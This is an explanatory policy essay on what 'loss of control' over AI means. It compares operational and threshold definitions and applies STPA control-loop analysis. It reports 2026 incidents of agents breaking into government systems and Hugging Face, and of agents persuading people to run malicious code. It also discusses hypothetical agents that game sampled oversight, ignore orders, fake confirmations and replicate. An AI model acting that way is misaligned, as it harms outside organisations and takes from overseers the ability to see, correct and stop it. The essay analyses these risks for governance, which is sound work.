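# What "loss of control" over AI means in risk assessment and international dialogue

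## What it means to control an AI system

In AI policy, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, supervise or restrain an AI system. Legislators, AI companies, researchers and diplomats mean different things by the phrase.

Suppose an AI system, working overnight on a task its owners gave it, enters another organisation's computer network without permission. The owners discover this the next day and shut the system down. Two officials could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the owners lost control. One might call it a loss of control because for some hours the system did things that nobody had allowed and nobody was watching. The other might say the owners kept control throughout, since they ended the intrusion as soon as they decided to.

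The official who sees a loss of control holds the operational reading, in which loss of control is an event that occurs when a system leaves its authorised scope or when its overseers cannot effectively supervise it or intervene. The colleague holds the threshold reading, in which loss of control is a condition that arises once a system's capabilities exceed what humans can oversee or reverse. These names are only a way to sort definitions, and many published definitions contain elements of both.

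"Loss of control" is used both broadly and narrowly. After OpenAI agents interfered with a German web portal in 2026, a European Commission spokesman told a Brussels briefing that this was not the first case of loss of control, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, limits the term to scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An intrusion that ends with a routine shutdown would not meet that definition.

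### Agents, scope and capability

Questions about control mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and are most pressing when these models work as agents. A chatbot replies to text, while an AI agent, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains, receives a goal and tools such as a web browser, code execution or login credentials. The agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, so its plan can change many times before anyone reads what it did.

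An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, tools and targets that the responsible people have permitted. Having access to a tool does not by itself bring its use within scope. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, make the same distinction more generally, calling the resources and opportunities within a system's reach its affordances and the authorisations it holds its permissions. A system whose affordances exceed its permissions can leave its authorised scope without breaking through any barrier.

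That happened in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for the test. One agent still invented several online identities and tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. On 18 June 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent did get past a barrier. It had a legitimate assignment to research public spending on healthcare, but after running into access blocks it broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached three other government systems.

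Two further terms are capability, which means the range of tasks a system can perform and how well, and propensity, which means its tendency to behave in a given way. A model may be able to write working malware but never do so unless a user asks, while a weaker model may repeatedly try to get round a restriction and fail each time. Bengio and colleagues treat capability and propensity as separate conditions for a severe loss of control. They add a third condition, a deployment environment that offers the opportunity, which depends on what the system is connected to, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do there. A customer-service chatbot lacks opportunities that the same model would have with access to cloud computing.

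### The four parts of control

Control over an AI system is the ability to direct it, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Published definitions tend to include only some of these abilities. The table compares four definitions. For the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, it uses wording from the code's definition of loss of control, as quoted by Stix and colleagues. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) come from the American and Chinese sides, respectively, of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

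| Source | Direct | Observe | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, "control" | influence behaviour as desired | not named | adjust | halt |
| EU code of practice | direct reliably | not named | modify | shut down |
| Tsinghua CISS, "control" | be in charge | test and evaluate | adjust the process | not named |
| Brookings, "governability" | fulfil intended functions | detect unintended consequences | avoid those consequences | disengage or deactivate |

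The parts of control can fail separately. A company might let an agent book staff travel and tell it to choose the cheapest reasonable fare. If the agent keeps buying flexible business-class tickets, direction has failed, but the finance team sees each charge, cancels the tickets and can switch the agent off. In a second case, the agent books exactly as instructed but also sends messages to hotels, some containing employees' passport numbers, and the dashboard shows only completed bookings. Staff could switch the agent off, but they don't know they have a reason to. In a third case, staff find the messages and forbid them, but the agent starts sending them again after every restart. They can see the problem and can end it by closing the service, but they cannot fix it while keeping the service running.

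*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical failure to stop a system. The operator of a military logistics system discovers bad data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The operator's screen shows confirmation that the suspension has worked. In fact, another agent acting for the system goes on redirecting shipments by a different channel until it is too late to cancel the changes safely. Observation has failed too, because the confirmation the operator sees is false.

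Observation deserves more attention than it gets in half of the definitions above, because people are unlikely to use an off switch if they do not know they need it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the compromise of Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. An OpenAI employee said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the company did not by default monitor the separate system where it ran models under evaluation.

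Delay also matters because an AI system may do things before it is stopped that stopping it cannot undo. Shutting down an agent, for example, does not unsend its emails or withdraw the passwords it has already copied to another machine. Recoverability refers to whether people can regain control after losing it, how fast, and with what losses.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person directs the harm. A criminal who has an agent break into a bank is still in control of that agent. Three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) made this distinction in voluntary practices of 16 October 2026. According to Eurasia Review, the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight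 and that no operator or adversary directed.

Hijacking is hard to classify as either loss of control or misuse. An attacker can take over someone else's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. The rightful operator then loses control to the attacker. Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, this would be misuse, because loss of control requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control. The new American practices also treat it separately. Bengio and colleagues do allow for a mixed case, in which someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape human control and then cannot regain control of it either.

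In an ordinary malfunction, an AI system fails to work as its developer or user intended, but people can still notice the failure and deal with it. For example, a chatbot might cite a non-existent precedent, which a lawyer deletes after checking the citation. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control within their broad category of malfunctions but separate it from these everyday reliability problems, because the severe scenarios would require AI systems to have far greater capabilities and use them to undermine oversight.

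Some critics think the term "loss of control" lets companies off lightly. After the Hugging Face attack, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil recalled a computer glitch that had grounded hundreds of American Airlines flights, and asked what people would have said if the airline had blamed a computer smarter than its staff. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead machine-learning ethics work at X, objected that developers give agents tools and credentials they don't need. Zee News' *AI goes rogue?* reports both remarks. They are good arguments about responsibility, but they don't show that the AI was under control, because bad design is a common way to lose control.

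A misaligned AI system has goals that tend to make it act in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. The agent was misaligned but entirely under control, because the researchers could watch it, retrain it or turn it off.

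Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, malfunctions that don't involve misaligned goals could still cause a loss of control. Misalignment is therefore one possible cause, and the Brookings glossary lists it alongside capabilities for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. Safety research follows the same division. One strand tries to give systems the intended objectives, and another relies on external control and security, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes.

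### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers used the term "loss of control" long before anyone applied it to AI. Stix and colleagues surveyed these older uses and found little in common among them. In aviation, the term can describe an aircraft that deviates from its intended flight path or a drone that no longer responds to its remote pilot. Road-safety regulators use it for a rotation that takes a car off the driver's intended path. Nuclear regulators use it for both a runaway chain reaction and a missing radioactive source.

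Safety engineers use a more general concept of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method from safety-critical industries that models people and machines together as a control system. A controller acts to keep a process within certain bounds, called safety constraints, and loses control when the process goes outside them. The loss need not be permanent or involve an intelligent machine, so a driver who skids and then straightens the car has lost control for a moment.

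The other line of thought starts with the founders of computing. Alan Turing concluded in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated 1965) explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

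People who quote Good often drop that condition, as Gizmodo pointed out. The condition is odd because Good expected humans to need the machine's advice on how to control it. His worry is close to the threshold reading of "loss of control", while the skidding car fits the operational reading. The use of one phrase for both helps explain much of the present confusion.

"Loss of control" is a fairly new label for the AI risk. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI, and most did not contain the phrase. Governments took up the subject in 2023, when the declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mentioned "issues of control". By 2025, the phrase "loss of control" appeared in the EU code, a California statute and a bill before the US Senate.

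### What depends on the meaning

What evaluators measure depends on which meaning they use. Those who use the operational meaning count breaches. The UK institute, for example, reported unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, but it had deliberately disabled some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary products. Evaluators who use the threshold meaning assess whether a model could evade monitoring, carry out long plans or copy itself to new hardware, even if it has never tried.

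Statements about loss of control can look contradictory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and he cited the Hugging Face attack. The attack took place between the two statements, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI did contain its agents, so the attack would not meet the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, and both statements could be true.

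Reporting duties depend on the same choice. Booth found that OpenAI had no legal obligation to disclose the July attack, because the state laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Australia's government complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the Medicare intrusion, which involved a portal of aggregate statistics and would fall far below those thresholds.

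The stakes are higher between states, because neither side can settle the meaning alone. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the leaders of China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. If the two governments then promised to notify each other of any loss of control, one using the operational reading would expect to hear about every serious unauthorised action by an agent. The other, using the threshold reading, could report nothing for years and believe it had kept its promise.

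## Loss of control as a failure of oversight in operation

The operational reading has two separate conditions. One is a departure, in which the system acts outside its authorised scope. The other is a failure of oversight, in which the people responsible cannot effectively supervise the system or intervene.

The word "effectively" matters because oversight can come too late. A company that can shut down an agent only after it has emptied a bank account has an off switch but no effective oversight. For AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition covers only failures of oversight. Unlike the operational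 reading, it excludes cases where an agent breaks its limits but staff can still halt it and undo what it did.

### Whether either condition is enough

Suppose a law firm has an agent that sorts documents and is allowed to open only the files of closed cases. It opens the file of a live case, an alarm sounds, and a clerk stops the agent two seconds later. The firm briefly failed to direct the agent but could still observe and stop it. Under the operational reading, this is a very small loss of control. If software had refused the request before the file opened, the firm would not have lost control, because the agent would have stayed within its scope. The attempt would still be worth recording as a sign of the agent's propensity to exceed that scope.

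Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices correctly for a month, and staff then discover that nobody ever connected its stop button. Drone pilots call a similar situation "lost link", which a National Academies glossary defines as a loss of the command link such that the remote pilot can no longer manage the aircraft's flight. The drone may then follow a procedure that another National Academies text describes as preprogrammed or predetermined. It may land where the pilot wanted even though the pilot had no control over the landing.

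Aviation accident statistics use a stricter definition. CICTT, a team that maintains standard categories for aviation accidents, counts a drone's lost data link as loss of control when there is a hazardous outcome involving a deviation from the intended flight path. A drone that loses its link and flies home safely would not qualify. For aircraft in general, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand defines loss of control as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight", and the two halves of this definition are much like those of the operational reading. It then calls loss of control an extreme manifestation of such a deviation, so a slight drift off course presumably does not count.

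These categories classify flights on which something has already gone wrong. A regulator who wants to know whether a firm can stop its agent must also consider the unconnected button, since only the agent's good behaviour prevented harm. Under the operational reading, either condition is therefore enough to count as loss of control. A departure usually has a logged time, while a failure of oversight can begin on the day a system goes into service and remain unknown until someone tries to intervene.

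### The control loop

The most developed account of oversight in operation comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on STAMP for finding possible causes in advance. STAMP covers accidents in which every part works, as well as the broken parts that traditional methods are designed to find.

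One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors and software both worked as designed. Engineers knew that sensors on the spacecraft's legs would give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA represents a system as control loops, each with five elements. The controller makes decisions. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an earlier study of STPA for AI, explains that a controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. The controller issues control actions, such as a command to brake, which act on the controlled process, such as an aircraft's wheels. It receives feedback, such as a reading of wheel speed, and has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the process. These beliefs can be wrong, so a controller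 may act sensibly on them and still cause an accident, as when a driver hits the wall behind a car because they believed it was in Park when it was in Reverse.

Control loops can be layered. Flight automation controls the brakes, and the pilots control the automation. Similarly, an AI agent can control a computer network while being part of the process that its human overseers control.

To use the method, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that would lead to those losses in the worst surroundings. They then draw the loops and ask how each control action could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, and say that the list is provably complete:

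- The controller does not give a command when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, uses the example of a computer that shifts a car into Park while it is moving.
- The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

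The last step is to find out why any of this might happen, and why a good command might have no effect. In a control diagram, the arrow from a pilot to an aircraft means only that the pilot can send commands to it. As Leveson and Thomas put it, the diagram "does not assume obedience". This makes the method easier to apply to AI agents, which may receive an instruction and not follow it.

### What the Arcadia Impact paper found

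In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues, of Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, used STPA to work out how AI in particular could break a control loop. They chose a simple loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI, with one channel for commands and another for feedback. They considered only the system in operation, and asked how an advanced AI could cause each element of the loop to fail.

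Many of the causes they found lie in how people make decisions. Regulators may have set no limits, or limits too vague to apply. A company may know that it should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because its business depends on the system. It may also drop its safeguards because it takes a period without accidents as proof that it never needed them. If the AI works much faster than its overseers, they have to predict what it will do instead of reacting, and their predictions may be poor.

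Overseers can also lose control because they are mistaken about the AI. They may be wrong about its goals, perhaps because it recognised their tests and behaved well in them. They may underestimate its abilities and use safeguards designed for a weaker system. They may also overestimate its abilities and rely on it for work it cannot do, so loss of control can result from a system's incompetence.

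The AI may also disregard commands that conflict with its goals, or give misleading feedback. Technical channels can also fail, for instance by delivering a command late. In a more exotic case, the AI manipulates the system that checks who is giving orders and treats its real controller as an impostor.

Barrett and colleagues applied their list to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads private chats and flags bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of its work. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats they will sample and follows their instructions only on those. In another, they order it to flag every use of a certain word. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms and ignores the order.

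STAMP and the operational reading differ on whether that refusal was a loss of control. Under STAMP, a system is under control if it stays within its safety constraints, and the agent may have kept it there by ignoring the order. In the operational reading, control depends on what the overseers have permitted, so they lost control of the agent unless they had allowed it to reject orders. The operational reading seems better for governance, because staff cannot tell a wise refusal from a dangerous one until they have investigated. Overseers can still authorise refusals where they are useful. Pilots, for example, may disobey air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it.

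The paper catalogues ways to lose control but gives no evidence about how often any of them occurs. Barrett and colleagues call the list preliminary, and they did not compare their framework with others. They left out systems that modify their own training and groups of AI agents. The framework also doesn't cover how to align an AI's goals or whether a company should deploy the system.

### An agent that manages servers

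A hypothetical example shows how the whole method works. A company lets an agent maintain its servers overnight. The agent may install updates, restart machines and delete temporary files. It may not delete backups, although its login credentials would let it. An engineer on call can suspend the agent but must first get a manager's approval, because suspending it interrupts the updates.

The analysis starts with a loss, here the permanent destruction of customer data. The hazard is that the agent can delete data faster than staff can notice and stop it. The safety constraint is the reverse of this hazard, that staff must be able to stop deletions before any data becomes unrecoverable.

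The next step is to describe the control loop. The engineer is the controller, and the control actions include suspending the agent and restricting its credentials. The controlled process consists of the agent and the servers. Monitoring software provides feedback in a report every 30 minutes. The engineer's process model is the belief that the agent is installing updates as usual. The agent also controls the servers and has its own process model, in which a folder called "old" contains temporary files, although it actually contains backups.

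The engineer's command to suspend the agent can be unsafe in each of the four ways.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The report shows more free disk space, which the engineer takes for good news |
| Given, and creates a hazard | The engineer suspends the agent halfway through a security update and leaves the servers exposed |
| Wrong time or order | The engineer suspends the agent after it has deleted the backups |
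| Wrong duration | The engineer ends the suspension before anyone has changed the agent's credentials |

The last step is to explain how each could come about. In the case of the late suspension, a disk fills up at 2:00 a.m., just after a monitoring report, and the agent starts deleting one backup a minute. The next report comes at 2:30. The engineer takes 5 minutes to understand it, and the manager takes another 15 to approve the suspension. The agent stops at 2:50, after about 50 deletions. The engineer followed the company's rules throughout, and the suspend command worked.

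Carlucci and colleagues identified the same two sources of delay when they analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Feedback may reach the controller late, or the organisation may take so long to decide that the right command no longer helps. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session has ended. A warning may therefore arrive after staff have accepted the agent's code.

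Knowing the causes, the company can compare remedies. If the engineer could suspend the agent without approval, the agent would delete about 35 backups instead of 50. An instant alert alone would cut the number to 20, and both changes together would cut it to 5. Credentials that did not work on backups would prevent all the deletions.

On the operational reading, the departure began with the first deletion at 2:00, but oversight had been failing since the agent's first night. Staff needed up to 50 minutes to stop an agent that could do damage within one minute, and this would have been true even if the disk had never filled up. Control still failed even if the company keeps copies of its backups elsewhere, which would make recoverability good and the harm small.

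Oversight can also fail because of a change that looks like an improvement. If the company installed a new model that worked ten times as fast, the agent could delete 500 backups in those 50 minutes, even though the rules had not changed. Carlucci and colleagues describe this as a sudden gap between what a new model does and the monitoring that staff calibrated to the old one.

### The argument for the operational reading

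The case for using "loss of control" in this sense rests on three premises.

1. A term used in governance should name something that people can observe.
2. Someone must be answerable for it.
3. Departures and failed interventions meet both conditions, in systems of any capability.

If they are right, lawmakers and diplomats have good reason to adopt the operational reading.

Observable criteria are practical because an inspector can compare a log of the agent's actions with its permissions, and can time a drill in which staff try to stop it. But the comparison works only if somebody wrote the permissions down and the log is accurate. An agent that falsifies its own records could completely hide a departure from its permissions.

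A rule is hard to enforce when nobody in particular is responsible for following it. Modelling oversight as a control loop helps because the analyst has to ask who gives each command. Carlucci and colleagues looked for the answer in AI developers' public safety documents and the laws that apply to them. They found no named person or team to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting a system. The documents named someone who could expand an AI's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people without saying so, but an outside regulator would not know whom to ask.

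The case of the server agent supports the claim about capability, since deleting the wrong folder required no special capability. The far more capable agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went beyond their authorised scope, and their overseers were late to notice.

Even so, the premises show that departures and failed interventions are worth defining, recording and making someone responsible for, but don't quite establish that these events should be called "loss of control". Someone who prefers the threshold reading could accept all three premises and call the events "control incidents", as the American agencies do in their voluntary practices. A capability test also produces an observable result, and a developer can be answerable for acting on it.

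### Objections

Most bugs meet neither condition, despite the complaint that the operational reading turns every bug into a loss of control. If the server agent installs an approved update that crashes a machine, and the engineer restores the machine, the agent has stayed within its scope and oversight has worked. Trivial departures are a harder case, because an agent that opens the canteen menu in a folder it had no permission to read has, strictly speaking, escaped control.

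STPA deals with such cases by requiring analysts to trace every unsafe control action to a hazard, and every hazard to a loss that somebody wants to prevent. Carlucci and colleagues similarly include ordinary software faults only when these could plausibly contribute to people losing control. Either rule would exclude the canteen menu. But applying these rules takes judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly derive different hazards from the same sources. Two governments that agree on the operational definition could therefore still disagree about which incidents to report.

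Another objection is that defining loss of control as a failure of oversight blames the operator, such as the engineer on call, for what the system does. Leveson and Thomas answer this kind of worry with the example of a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a halt, and without that feedback pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The owners could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to change the software.

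The server company's engineer was in a similar position. Responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose half-hourly reports, required the manager's approval and gave the agent credentials it did not need. This defence works only if the analysis extends far enough up the organisation. Barrett and colleagues studied in detail a loop that does not include the managers and regulators above the human controller, and an investigator who stopped at the same point could easily blame the engineer.

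The strongest objection to the operational reading is that it misses dangers that have not yet appeared. An AI system might be able to defeat all its safeguards but never have tried. Its logs would show no departures, and it might stop promptly in every drill.

Analysts can start System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) when a system is only a concept, without waiting for an accident. The method considers the worst case even where safeguards exist. Carlucci and colleagues found several potential weaknesses without any incident to study. For example, when an agent submits code with an explanation, the human reviewer may check that the two match instead of judging the code independently. Staff may also grant more and more exceptions to an agent's restrictions, or remove monitoring rules because they have never caught anything. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could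 not confirm that any of this happens in practice.

The reply is much less convincing when the danger comes from abilities that the AI conceals. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that nothing in the system deliberately works against the controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would apply to AI far more intelligent than people, and say that there can be no evidence yet. Taken literally, the operational definition does cover a system that could override its off switch, because its overseers cannot effectively intervene even if it always obeys. But a drill would not reveal this if the system cooperated, so evaluators would have to find out what it can do, regardless of what it has done so far.

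## Loss of control as a point reached at some level of capability

Under the threshold reading, people have lost control of a system once it can prevent them from noticing what it does or from regaining control, even if it never does so. Only capabilities that affect oversight matter. A chess program plays moves that no grandmaster can fully judge, but it can't stop anyone from closing it. A model that plays chess badly but can copy itself to computers its owners don't know about is much closer to the threshold.

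Writers disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be for humans to lose control of it. Stix and colleagues found that some tie loss of control to AI more intelligent than humans, and others to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at all cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell writes only of a "sufficiently capable machine". The 2024 Gladstone Action Plan describes a system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the early literature on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not.

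### Three meanings of "threshold"

A town sits behind a levee. When the river reaches three metres, officials phone the residents. At four metres, the water would pour in if the levee had a gap. At five metres, it runs over the top and floods the town. People could call any of these heights the flood threshold.

"Threshold" is ambiguous in the same way when people talk about AI:

- A constitutive threshold is a level of capability at which people have, by definition, lost control. This is the sense in the threshold reading.
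- An enabling threshold is a level at which loss of control becomes possible, if other conditions also hold. The system might need a tendency to resist its overseers, for example, or access to the internet.
- A warning threshold is a level at which somebody has decided to act. The capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves are of this kind.

An argument fails if it changes what it means by a "threshold for loss of control" partway through. Suppose a developer announces only that its new model has reached the level at which company rules require stronger safeguards. A newspaper then reports that AI has crossed the threshold for loss of control, and a reader wrongly concludes that nobody can switch the model off.

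The mistake can also make people too confident. A minister might say that a model cannot escape control because it is below the developer's warning threshold. That follows only if the developer set the warning threshold below the enabling threshold, and the enabling threshold may be unknown.

A popular metaphor can cause the same confusion. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we were past it. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains that the metaphor stands for a system that can improve itself autonomously. But that ability is at most an enabling threshold for loss of control, because a company whose AI could improve itself might still be able to turn off the computers.

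Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, used two meanings of control in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. He said that "we can't control AI as it exists right now", and also that self-improvement was the most likely "point of no return". His remark about present systems makes better sense on the operational reading, because if people had already lost control in the threshold sense, the point of no return would have passed.

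### The definition in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced the quoted phrase with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The two definitions can classify the same case differently. If a rogue system had spread through a thousand data centres, and shutting them all down for a week would certainly end it, there would be a clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 definition arguably would not apply. The 2026 definition would, because that path would be extremely expensive. If instead an agent vanished from its developer's network and nobody had any idea how to find it, there would be no clear path to regaining control.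 But if an engineer found the only copy a week later and deleted it in five minutes, regaining control would have taken little effort.

Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a very difficult and costly recovery would count. The new wording settles this but does not define "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response framework on the difference between costly and impossible recovery.

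Both editions list capabilities that could, in some combination, let a system undermine human control.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of control | No clear path | Extremely costly or impossible |
| Capabilities on both lists | Acting as an agent, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, persuasion, autonomous replication and adaptation | The same |
| Capabilities on one list only | Scheming, AI development, offensive cyber capabilities, general research and development | Oversight evasion |
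| Systems at the time | Not capable of undermining human control | Early signs of relevant capabilities, below the level needed |

Theory of mind here means the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs and motives. A system has situational awareness if it can use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it. The shorter list in 2026 probably doesn't reflect a change of view, because Bengio and colleagues call it non-exhaustive and elsewhere in their report still connect AI research and cyberattacks with loss of control.

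Both editions treat these capabilities as preconditions for loss of control, so the threshold is an enabling one. Neither edition says where it lies, because experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough.

Whether a system meets the definition depends on whether people can regain control of it. A system of modest ability could meet it if its copies had spread so widely that nobody could remove them at a bearable cost, while a far more capable system would not if it ran on one isolated computer that its operators could switch off. The definition and the threshold reading both concern a loss that people cannot easily reverse, but the definition applies only when systems actually operate outside anyone's control. The threshold reading also applies to an obedient system that is capable of doing so.

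### The argument for securing control in advance

The threshold reading matters mainly because of an argument for acting before anything has gone wrong.

1. People control a system only if they can detect unwanted behaviour and correct it.
2. A system's ability to avoid detection and correction grows with its capabilities.
3. Safeguards may not improve as fast.
4. Past some level of capability, people could not reverse a failure of control.
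5. Developers must therefore secure control before any system reaches that level.

The first premise seems close to a truism, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humanity could in principle keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling the AI. AI could also disrupt the food supply so badly that people lost control of it, even though no AI had gained control of anything. The argument requires only the narrower notion of controlling a system.

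The argument for the second premise is that the skills that make an agent useful, such as planning around obstacles, also help it evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that penalising models for trying to evade oversight can lead them to hide their attempts better.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws, mostly because artificial experiments may not predict behaviour in real use. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible, since a model that answers questions about itself correctly may have memorised the answers. But they considered only systems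 available up to mid-2025, and they stress that their verdict sets no limit on what more capable systems might do.

The third premise is only that safeguards *may* fall behind. They might keep up, because AI can also help people supervise other AI. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that as safeguards improve, a system needs greater capabilities to undermine them. But competition can push companies to accept greater risks. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, safeguards are already close to falling behind.

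On the fourth premise, Axios also describes a scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. If their former owner then turned off its own machines, the agents would keep running. This is a plausible way for control to become irrecoverable, but it depends on banks, cloud companies and governments failing to cut the agents off.

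Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the irreversible failure would be bad enough to justify the measures needed to prevent it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observed that an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic". The 2025 edition gives the analogy of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, combined the two claims in September 2026 when he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He sees a "meaningful risk" of this, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

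### Recursive self-improvement

Capabilities could grow much faster than safeguards if AI systems took over building better AI systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to expand its capacity to improve. Learning to write faster code only makes an AI better at a task. The improvement is recursive if the AI finds a better way to train its successor, and the successor finds a better way still. This might result in a runaway process, which I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion."

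In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how such an explosion could happen through software alone. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. As AI systems become better at research, a company gains a larger and faster research workforce without hiring anyone. That workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

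Research also becomes harder as people exhaust the easy ideas. Economists compare these two forces with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research:

- if *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

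Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

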